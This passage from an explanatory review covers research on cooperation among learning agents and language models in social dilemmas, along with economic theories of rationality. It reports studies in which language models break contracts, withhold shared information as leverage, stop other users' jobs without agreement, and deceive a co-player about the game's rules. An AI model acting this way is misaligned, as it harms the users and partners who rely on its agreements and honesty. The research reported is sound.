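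With the larger reward, populations that used both kinds of punishment cooperated most but earned the lowest total. They had twice as many chances to punish and kept punishing some cooperators, which reduced reward by 10 each time. Populations with direct punishment and partner choice cooperated slightly less but earned the most.

### Letting a mediator choose

A mediator chooses moves for the players that delegate to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. In the running example, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If the co-player delegates, a player earns 3 by delegating and 1 by defecting independently. If the co-player does not delegate, delegating gives the same result as defecting, so delegating is never worse than defecting. But it is still an equilibrium for both players to defect independently, because neither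 gains by delegating alone.

The mediator can be a learning agent too. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents decide every k steps whether to commit to a mediator for the next k steps. The mediator learns to maximise the total reward of the agents that have committed to it.

### Comparing the devices

Most experiments test one device with agents built for it, which makes the devices hard to compare. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, avoided this problem by using language models, which can read the rules of any game. They chose four social dilemmas:

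| Game | What players choose | All cooperate | All defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | To cooperate or defect | 2 each | 1 each |
| **Traveler's dilemma** | A price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both get the lower one, plus 2 for the lower bidder and minus 2 for the higher | 5 each | 2 each |
| **Trust game** | One player whether to invest, the other whether to share the returns | 10 each | 4 each |
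| **Public goods game, three players** | Whether to put 1 into a fund that grows by half and pays everyone equally | 1.5 each | 1 each |

The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Their instructions were to maximise their own points. The researchers tried every combination of models in each game three times, both without any device and with each of the following:

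- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners each round and see the new partner's recent games. In a fuller version, they also see the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediators and contracts:** each player proposes one, the players vote, and each then decides whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract.

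In the unmodified games, five of the six agents nearly always defected. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in most games but only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

| Device | Equal mix of models | After evolutionary pressure |
|---|---|---|
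| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, fuller version** | 0.23 | Not measured |
| **Reputation** | 0.32 | Not measured |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediators** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

To simulate evolutionary pressure, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and let those with above-average payoffs become more common over 1,000 steps. This selection removed the more cooperative agents when there was no device, but with repetition, mediators or contracts it favoured agents that used the device well. The models did not learn, so scores near 1 describe the surviving agents, not the original six.

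Tewolde and colleagues proved that contracts, mediators, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can all support full cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium, provided that further rounds are likely enough for the devices that depend on them. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium. The theory therefore does not predict the gaps in the table, which reflect how well the models used each device. With reputation, for instance, the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. With mediators, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest.

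Contracts and mediators had an advantage because one good proposal could serve the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. But contracts could divide the gains unequally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged a payoff of 1.14, more than it would have received under full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

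### Where enforcement comes from

A natural objection is that these devices assume reliable enforcement, which is the hardest part. Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts change the agents' rewards directly, so an agent cannot break one, and the mediators in CoopEval always follow their announced plans. If the aim is to explain how self-interested agents come to cooperate, assuming perfect enforcement leaves out much of the explanation. The objection is weaker against repetition and partner choice, where players need only respond to what others have done.

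In the undergraduate thesis *Escaping the State of Nature*, Long (2019) tried to explain the enforcer as well as the cooperation. The thesis starts from Thomas Hobbes's claim that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but words". Its Q-learners could vote to establish a sovereign that changed their rewards, and they learned to cooperate. This explains why agents might want an enforcer, but Long still programmed in the vote's effect and the sovereign's power over everyone's rewards.

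Agents often break agreements when nothing enforces them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks of uncertain prices and deliveries. With partners who kept their side, the models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of episodes, even when it was easy to keep. Telling the models not to break the contract, or describing institutional incentives to them, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1% but also lowered their earnings considerably.

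Artificial agents may be able to commit more credibly than people, because a program can carry out their agreements automatically. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models that needed each other's coloured chips to cross a board. In one version, players promised to supply chips for each other's later moves but could break the promise. In another, they negotiated a contract, and a program enforced it by transferring the chips when they came due. A player who could not supply the chips it owed scored zero. Contracts that the models negotiated themselves led to better cooperative outcomes than ordinary trading.

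The same study also gives a reason why artificial agents might be less credible than people when nothing enforces their promises. Their operators can start and stop them at will, so they may never build up a lasting reputation. Automatic enforcement makes up for this only where a program can observe and control what the agents promised. A program can transfer chips or money, but it cannot make a caterer deliver good food. Some of Wyse and colleagues' contracts were in ordinary language, so another language model had to judge which moves they covered. Players then have to trust that model and whoever runs it.

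## How language-model agents behave in social dilemmas

Most of the learners described so far started out acting at random and learned about cooperation only from the rewards in the game. A language model already has tendencies from earlier training when it starts to play. It has learned to continue human text, including stories about trust and textbooks on game theory, and its developer has usually trained it further to be helpful. A researcher can then train it on the rewards of a game, or just tell it in a prompt to maximise its own points.

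A language model is self-interested in the same sense as other learning agents only if it was trained on its own reward. A model that was only given an instruction may follow it well, badly or not at all. If it defects, it may be pursuing its own points, misreading the task, or repeating the textbook answer that rational players defect.

These explanations predict different behaviour. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player facing tit-for-tat earns 14 by always defecting, 30 by always cooperating, and 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting. A model that pursues its own points and treats its co-player as likely to reciprocate should cooperate until roughly the last round. A model that repeats the textbook answer will defect throughout. A model that has misread the task should also do badly in games where its own interest and the group's coincide.

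### What reinforcement learning does to cooperative models

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own reward while playing against copies of themselves in three games of ten rounds each. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, but its moves were labelled A and B so that the models could not simply recognise it. In another, two players divided hats, books and balls whose values both could see.

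The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. In each round, two players divide ten coins. The player with the winning rock-paper-scissors hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1, but each player sees only its own hand. They send each other a message and then claim coins at the same time. If they claim more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. If the player with the losing hand claims nothing, the other can earn 100. If both claim all ten, the player with the losing hand earns 5 and the other earns only 50. Because the hands change between rounds, two honest and generous players average 50 each per round, compared with 27.5 each for two greedy players.

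In the prisoner's dilemma, every model initially earned more than the reward for mutual defection but ended up defecting. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before returning to it, while Llama and Gemma started with low rewards and moved directly to greedy play. The agents in Trust-and-Split told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins, so they apparently had not misread the game. The models' cooperative habits did not keep them from the greedy play that small independent learners often settle into.

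The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, the shaping method based on reciprocity. For half of the games, on average, they drew the co-player from earlier versions of the agent. The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split:

| Agent | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on its own reward** | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
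| **Trained on the sum of both rewards** | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Trained with Advantage Alignment** | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents trained on the sum cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but greedy agents exploited them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated somewhat less but were much better protected against exploitation. Their average of 41.6 includes two of the eight training runs that ended in greedy play, so the other six must have averaged about 46. When the researchers removed the Advantage Alignment term and kept everything else, all runs in all three games became greedy.

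Another experiment tested how easily a new learner could exploit a model that had stopped learning. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, a small Qwen model began to gain an advantage after about 50 updates. One of its tactics was to claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. The larger model accepted this, so its generosity in those rounds came from a mistake about the rules. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new learner found no similar weakness and learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it more.

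Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two splitting games. Training with Advantage Alignment requires access to the co-player's rewards, although the finished agent does not need them. The method also failed in all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, when the model's output became garbled.

### One language model shaping another

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model can steer what another learns. Both players started as the same small open model, Gemma 2 2B. They met for five episodes of 20 rounds, and the ordinary learner updated after each episode. The shaper updated only after all five, using its total reward. Its prompt also contained a running count of how often each joint move had occurred, which gave it a record of how the learner was changing.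 The average rewards per round after training were:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally stopped cooperating almost entirely. The learner earned far less than the payoff of 1 it could have secured by defecting. As with M-FOS and small networks, the learner probably adapted too slowly to protect its payoff.

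Self-interested shaping helped both players in Stag Hunt, where 90% of the runs with two ordinary learners had settled on hunting hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, it led to mutual cooperation only after Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own reward for that outcome. They also tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, which made it best for the shaper to cooperate while its co-player defected, as the team agent does with a constant defector. These results come from one small model that answered with a single word, so they don't show whether larger models that can talk and reason would be harder to shape.

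### Twenty-five models in 38 games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers without training them. The models behaved fairly similarly in games of coordination and competition, but in ten "cooperation games" the average rate of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public-goods games, and others such as splitting a restaurant bill. Most lasted ten rounds. The prompt gave the number of rounds, labelled the moves with neutral letters, and listed everything that had happened so far.

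An average over such different games is a rough measure. In two of the four prisoner's dilemmas, the temptation payoff is 6 or 7 while mutual cooperation pays 3, so two players who take turns exploiting each other do as well as two constant cooperators, or better. Affonso would count such a pair as cooperating only half the time. The models' responses to their co-players' moves are more informative:

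| Model | Overall | After the co-player cooperated | After the co-player defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The overall rates also depend on whom the models played. Nine larger models, including Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one trial for each combination. The 16 others, mostly smaller, also played one another. Opus 4.6's co-players had cooperated before 72% of its moves, compared with 50% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If we apply Opus 4.6's two response rates to Haiku's mix of co-players, Opus 4.6's cooperation after the first round falls from about 68% to 49%, which removes much of the gap between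 the two models. The same correction would barely change GPT-5 Nano's rate, because it hardly ever cooperated whatever its co-player had done.

GPT-5 Nano's behaviour fits the textbook explanation best. It cited the dominant strategy as its reason for defecting, and its answers used words like "optimal" and "equilibrium" unusually often. Yet this policy is a poor way to earn points, since it scores 14 against tit-for-tat when 32 is possible. Gemini 3 Pro suddenly switched to defection in round 10, as we would expect from a model that pursues its own points and takes into account that nobody can retaliate after the last round.

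Opus 4.6 gave up points by cooperating in the last round. Affonso suggests that it treats cooperation as valuable in itself, noting that it still mentioned fairness in its written reasoning at the end, but accepts that it may simply not have applied the end-of-game argument. Either way, its play did not maximise its own points. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated after 22% of its co-players' defections but after only 14% of their cooperative moves. This pattern rewards co-players for defecting and fits neither self-interest nor the textbook account.

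Affonso attributes the differences in cooperation mainly to the models' developers. All four larger Claude models cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, but OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 54%, so the developer is often a poor predictor of a model's cooperation rate. Cooperation appears to decline across OpenAI's small models, from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time.

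### Why the same model can cooperate or defect

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that nearly always defected in CoopEval's unmodified games, but it cooperated 69% of the time in Affonso's. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the set-up. CoopEval's unmodified games lasted a single round, and the prompt told the models to maximise their own points. In a single round, a model defects whether it is maximising its points or repeating the textbook answer, so its choice does not reveal which it is doing. When the same models in CoopEval played each other repeatedly, they achieved most of the possible gains from cooperation, which suggests that they were not just repeating the textbook answer.

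Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, examined the effect of repetition more closely by having seven open models play copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds in four games. The prompt told the agents that another round would follow with a probability of, for example, 99%, and that they should aim for long-term reward. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated in between 3% and 82% of rounds when they could see no past rounds, but all seven cooperated at least 99% of the time when they could see one. The expected length of the game was the same, but seeing the last round allowed the agents to respond to each other's moves.

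| Model | Set-up | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | One round, told to maximise its own points (CoopEval) | Almost none |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | Mostly ten rounds, fixed strategies (Affonso) | 69% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | Mostly ten rounds, varied co-players (Affonso) | 20% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | Long prisoner's dilemma, a copy of itself, one past round visible (Liu and colleagues) | 100% |

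These rows differ in their games, co-players and wording, among other things, so a model's cooperation rate in one study poorly predicts its rate in another. Wording alone can have a large effect, as the experiments on price-setting models showed. Affonso planned to test cover stories, stated goals and personalities but did not run those versions at scale.

### When a longer memory reduces cooperation

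In most of Liu and colleagues' games, agents cooperated more when they could see one or two past rounds, but a longer history often reduced cooperation. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, the agents did not sustain near-complete cooperation as the visible history grew to 80 rounds. In the public-goods game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in 75% of rounds when it could see two past rounds and 4% when it could see 80. The prisoner's dilemma was mostly an exception, as five of the seven models kept cooperation at or very near 100% whenever they could see at least one past round.

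This can happen if, for example, two players defect whenever they can see a past defection. After one accidental defection, both keep defecting until no defection is visible. To return to cooperation, they must both cooperate by accident for as many rounds in a row as they can see, which is two rounds if they see two and 80 if they see 80.

Liu and colleagues tested several explanations. In the Trust Game, they kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced most of it with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so the length of the prompt was not the main problem. This result does not distinguish retaliation from simply continuing the pattern in the history, because a cooperative history would restore cooperation in both cases.

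Removing the written reasoning usually weakened the effect. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 100% of rounds without written reasoning and 6.9% with it. The reasoning often listed past defections, which may have made another one easier to justify. But a model that answers without reasoning might simply repeat its earlier moves, which would look like steady cooperation if the game began with cooperation.

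The researchers also trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term gains, taken from the public-goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 35% to 100% in the Trust Game, which it had not trained on. The researchers had selected the examples by style of reasoning, not by the final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. Mistral may therefore have learned either to look ahead or to cooperate regardless. Testing it with a partner that always defects would help show which.

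Self-interest explains part of the decline, because defecting can be the best reply to a co-player that defects most of the time, even when the goal is a high long-term reward. But self-interest does not explain why the agents let cooperation break down. When two copies of Gemma 3 12B played the Trust Game, their average reward fell from 8.59 with two past rounds visible to 5.19 with 80, so neither copy benefited from the longer record.

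### Withholding help that costs nothing

In the games so far, a model usually has something to gain by defecting. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that incentive. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent lost nothing by sending a piece and kept its own copy, and the prompt told all agents to maximise the group's total revenue. Agents that always asked, shared and submitted finished about 204 tasks.

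Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eight models from 2025, reached 79% of that number. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system made all the requests, and the agents still had to choose to share. In the other, the system answered every request, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit the work.

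| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| **o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1 mini did badly even when it received every piece it asked for, so much of its trouble was in carrying out the task. o3's problem was clearly the shortage of help. About 39% of its private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and one described a piece as "a great bargaining chip". Nothing in the rules required bargaining. o3 seems to have misread a cooperative task as a market, perhaps out of a habit learned from text about negotiation. Narrow self-interest cannot explain the withholding, since the sender gained nothing from it, and neither can the instruction, which favoured sharing.

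Giving the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece it sent raised o3's output by 191%, to roughly half of the maximum. Spelling out the best policy, including sending what others ask for, raised it by 83%. The bonus result suggests that o3 responds to its own payoff, but an agent that neither gains nor loses by sharing should be indifferent to sharing rather than obstruct it.

The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. Yadav and colleagues class it as unwilling to cooperate because it scored only 17% when the system made the requests. Without automation, though, it answered 95% of requests and finished three times as many tasks, so the automated requests may have changed its behaviour in some other way. The question in the paper's title also remains open, because capability and performance had almost no correlation (0.16) across the eight models, which are too few to detect a modest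 one.

### One agent for each user

Agents often work for different people, whose interests partly conflict. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that served everyone. They used 77 scenarios and newer models than the other studies: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6, and Qwen3.8-max. The table shows how the two Claude models did when team members could message one another:

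| Task | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator / team | Sonnet 5: coordinator / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharing a computing budget** | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| **Merging code before a deadline** | Value of merged work, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| **Booking urgent patients at a full clinic** | Patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |

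In a fourth task, arranging group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

This resembles a social dilemma, but the coordinator differs from a team in two ways. It has no single user to favour, and it has everyone's requests in one place. A team might therefore do worse because its agents put their own users first, or because they fail to coordinate even when nobody gains from the failure.

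Much of the evidence points to failed coordination. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The inactive agents helped neither their own users nor the group. In the group-order task, other agents nearly always passed the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent committed before the message entered its context. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% when the same scenarios were rerun without the check.

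Some behaviour did look like a conflict between users. When sharing a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, presumably because an agent was setting priorities. The interference disregarded other users, but it was not an obvious cause of the group's low score.

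Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own helped at every team size, even when it could only give advice. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. A lead that only advises cannot change the agents' incentives or force them to obey, so the agents must have been willing to cooperate once the lead proposed a plan. At the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised Opus 5's teams from 71% to 95%. The coordinator reached 84%, but it did not have those instructions.

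None of these fixes removes the underlying conflict. When the budget cannot cover every job, the best result for the group leaves some users with less than they asked for. An agent that drops its own user's job to follow the lead's plan has cooperated with the other agents, but its user may reasonably question whether it was acting in the user's interest.

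## The assumptions about rationality taken from economics

Researchers often judge an agent, whether a small network or a language model, by what a rational player would have done in its place. This standard comes from economics and combines four assumptions:

- **Fixed preferences.** The modeller specifies what each player wants before the game starts, and nothing in the game changes it. Economists call such preferences exogenous because they come from outside the model.
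- **Consistent maximisation.** Each player chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.
- **Knowledge of the game.** Each player knows the rules and everyone's payoffs, and can work out all the consequences.
- **Rational co-players.** Each player expects the others to be rational, and expects them to expect the same in return.

Sen's critique made clear that selfishness is a separate assumption. Fudenberg and Levine (2007) point out in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning* that even together, the four assumptions do not guarantee an equilibrium. In Chicken, each driver may expect the other to swerve and therefore drive on, so they crash even though both chose rationally given what they expected.

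### What learning agents keep

| Assumption | Independent learner | Shaping agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed preferences** | Keeps | Keeps |
| **Consistent maximisation** | Keeps as an aim, reaches it approximately at best | The same |
| **Knowledge of the game** | Drops | Drops in most recent methods |
| **Rational co-players** | Drops, and treats co-players as part of the environment | Expects co-players to learn, not to be rational |

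The assumption that players know the game is the least realistic of the four. If two players meet for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a complete plan has to give a move for each of 349,525 possible histories, so the number of plans has more than 100,000 digits. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) argue in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* that nobody can search such a space, so equilibria are a poor guide to behaviour in complex games. A Q-learner avoids the search by updating one action-value estimate at a time.

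In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon objected that people have limited information, time and computing ability. He called choice under these limits bounded rationality. A boundedly rational person may "satisfice", or take an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The person's aspiration level sets what counts as good enough.

Suppose two players in the running example repeat their last move if it earned at least 2 and otherwise switch. They are content with 3 or 4 but not with 0 or 1, so their rule is win-stay, lose-shift. If both start by defecting, they earn 1 each, switch, and cooperate from then on. Neither has compared two options or looked ahead. The outcome depends on their aspiration level, here 2. At 0.5 they would be content with mutual defection, and at 3.5 they would keep switching between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

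Like Simon's agent, a Q-learner has limited information and computation, but it seeks the best outcome, as defined by a fixed reward, whereas Simon's agent accepts one that is good enough.

### How people divide money

Economists have used the ultimatum game to test whether real people behave like the rational, selfish player. A proposer offers part of a sum of money to a responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if not, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible.

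Henrich, Boyd and colleagues report in *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective* that university students playing the ultimatum game offer 40% to 45% on average and reject offers of 20% about half the time. A selfish proposer could also make such offers. If responders always accept $40 out of $100 but accept $20 only half the time, offering $40 earns the proposer $60, while offering $20 earns $40 on average. Rejections are harder to reconcile with selfishness, because the responder gives up money and will not meet the proposer again. Envy could explain them. With an envy weight of α = 1, receiving $20 while the proposer keeps $80 is worth 20 − 60 = −40 to the responder, who therefore prefers to reject the offer and leave both with nothing.

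Henrich and colleagues wanted to know whether this behaviour was peculiar to students. They took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, where pairs played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. Some of the societies also played a one-round public-goods game:

| Society | Average ultimatum offer | Offers rejected | Average public-goods contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
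| **Aché (Paraguay)** | 48% | 0 of 51 | 65% |
| **Orma (Kenya)** | 44% | 2 of 56 | 58% |
| **Tsimane (Bolivia)** | 37% | 0 of 70 | 54% |
| **Hadza (Tanzania)** | 33% | 13 of 55 | Not played |
| **Machiguenga (Peru)** | 26% | 1 of 21 | 22% |

Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to 58% across the societies. No society behaved as the selfish model predicts in every respect, but responders in about half of them came close. The Tsimane accepted every offer, although nearly half of the offers were 30% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers above 50% about as often as low ones. Neither selfishness nor a dislike of inequality easily explains this. A responder offered $60 of $100 would get $20 more than the proposer, and guilt over each dollar of that difference would have to outweigh $3 of gain to make refusing worthwhile.

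In most groups, proposers in the ultimatum game offered more than the amount that would have maximized their earnings, given how often responders actually refused. Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the gap. Even the Shona of Zimbabwe, who would have needed the least risk aversion of these groups to explain their offers, would have had to value a gamble worth $4.50 on average at only four cents. But proposers did not know the rejection rates, and Henrich and colleagues found that pessimism about them could account for most of the high offers. The dictator game gives clearer evidence of generosity because the recipient cannot refuse. Orma, Hadza and Tsimane players still gave away 20% to 32% on average.

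Differences between societies mattered more than differences between individuals. People offered more where they traded more in markets and where daily life rewarded cooperation more. Age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict what a person did. These results are evidence against assuming that everyone has the same preferences, although each person's preferences might still be fixed by the time they play.

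### Generosity or confusion

In repeated public-goods games, people usually contribute a lot at first and less as the game goes on. One explanation is that generous players become disappointed in the others. Another is that many players misunderstand the game and gradually learn that contributing loses them money.

*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) separated the two explanations by changing what players saw after each round. The 616 participants, mostly Swiss university students, played nine rounds in groups of four. Contributors got back 40% of what they put in, as in the earlier public-goods example. Some players saw only their own earnings, and others saw only what their group had contributed. Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points per round faster among players who saw their earnings, while seeing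 the group's contributions had little or no effect. If disappointment had caused the decline, contributions should have fallen when players could see what the others gave.

In an earlier experiment, people contributed about the same amount whether or not they knew their contributions helped others, and making the benefit to others clearer lowered contributions. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West compared the two explanations using data from 237 published games and also favoured learning from payoffs.

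Other researchers dispute how much confusion explains. Camerer (2013) argued in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality* that evidence from different experimental treatments, cultures and brain studies shows that people help deliberately. In a more recent pair of experiments, players had to pass a quiz before playing, and the researchers concluded that at most 4% misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) reply in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of the players in one of these experiments still got a different comprehension question wrong. The share of players who appear confused evidently depends on which comprehension question they are asked.

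Confusion probably explains much of the giving in public-goods games, where players have to work out that contributing makes them poorer even though it enriches the group. It explains gifts in the dictator game less convincingly, because that game is hard to misunderstand.

Independent learners also learn from their own payoffs, so they may describe people better than the fully rational player does. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, report a test using ten randomly selected games in which one player's gain was the other's loss. They asked how many pairs of people one would have to observe for their average behaviour to predict a new pair as well as a given model did. The answer was about 17 pairs for a simple learning model and about one for the equilibrium prediction.

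Such models fail when the same two people keep meeting. In an experiment that Erev and Roth describe, people played 300 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. By the last 50 rounds, fixed pairs cooperated 65% of the time, whereas simple learners would have drifted towards defection. When the experimenter reshuffled partners after every round, cooperation fell to 15%, much closer to what the models predict. Players have little reason to teach a partner to cooperate if they will rarely meet again.

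### Acting as the situation requires

All these explanations start with a person who wants something, and they differ over what that is. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) instead models a person as something like a language model that has absorbed a culture and acts by continuing familiar patterns.

In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. Her memory supplies "Alice is hungry" and "Alice likes to eat apples", and the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers a friend asking her to save it, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. At no point does the model give either fruit a value. The full argument has six premises:

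1. Adults come to a situation already trained on their culture's language and habits.
2. They act by completing a pattern. In effect, they answer three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do here?
3. A community's habits of approval and disapproval, from smiles to prison sentences, determine which conduct is appropriate.
4. Listing options, predicting their consequences and choosing the best is one such pattern. People learn it, and some communities enforce it. Economists, for example, reject papers that break the axioms of expected utility.
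5. Pattern completion can therefore produce calculating behaviour as well as habit and custom. Preferences are a result of the process, so the modeller need not supply them.
6. Rational-choice theory needs both a drive to maximise and a utility function from outside. If two theories explain the same facts, we should prefer the one with fewer assumptions.

Leibo and colleagues conclude that pattern completion is the better theory and that rationality is itself a norm, which people follow where their community expects it.

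The second premise has some support. Leibo and colleagues cite a study of expert Hadza bow makers, who did not know some of the trade-offs in bow design and often justified their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way. The ultimatum game results also support it, since Henrich and colleagues found that play often resembled everyday dealings in the players' society. But neither finding rules out self-interest. A bow maker who cannot test every alternative has good reason to copy a design that has fed his elders.

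The theory mainly concerns behaviour towards strangers. A longer first version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), explains that what is appropriate between friends depends on their shared history, as when they take turns paying for dinner. The theory is therefore not meant to replace models of reciprocity between two players who know each other.

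### How a rational-choice theorist could reply

One reply is that incentives still predict behaviour. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, found that contestants on the game show *Golden Balls* cooperated less when more money was at stake. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives matter but argue that pattern completion can also explain this effect. But a theorist who assumes that people weigh money against a limited concern for others can predict the direction of the effect from the payoffs alone, whereas predicting it from learned patterns requires already knowing how people in that culture behave when the stakes are high.

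But incentives do not always work as expected. In the experiments in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, people did not contribute significantly more when contributions produced larger benefits, although someone who gives weight to others' gains should contribute more as those gains grow. Henrich and colleagues also note that raising the sum in ultimatum games to as much as three months' income barely changes the results.

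A rational-choice theorist can also model norms as equilibria. Each driver does best on whichever side of the road everyone else uses, which explains why norms can be arbitrary and still bind people. The model can also include disapproval in the payoffs. If disapproval lowers a defector's payoff by s in the running example, the advantage of defecting falls from 1 to 1 − s, and cooperating becomes the better choice once s is above 1.

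Leibo and colleagues object that such models depend too much on numbers that the modeller has to choose. Here, the model predicts that everyone defects when s = 0.9 and that everyone cooperates when s = 1.1, and it would be hard to measure disapproval that precisely. The modeller must also explain why anyone disapproves if doing so reduces their own reward. Pattern completion explains this more easily, because people who disapprove out of habit need no further incentive.

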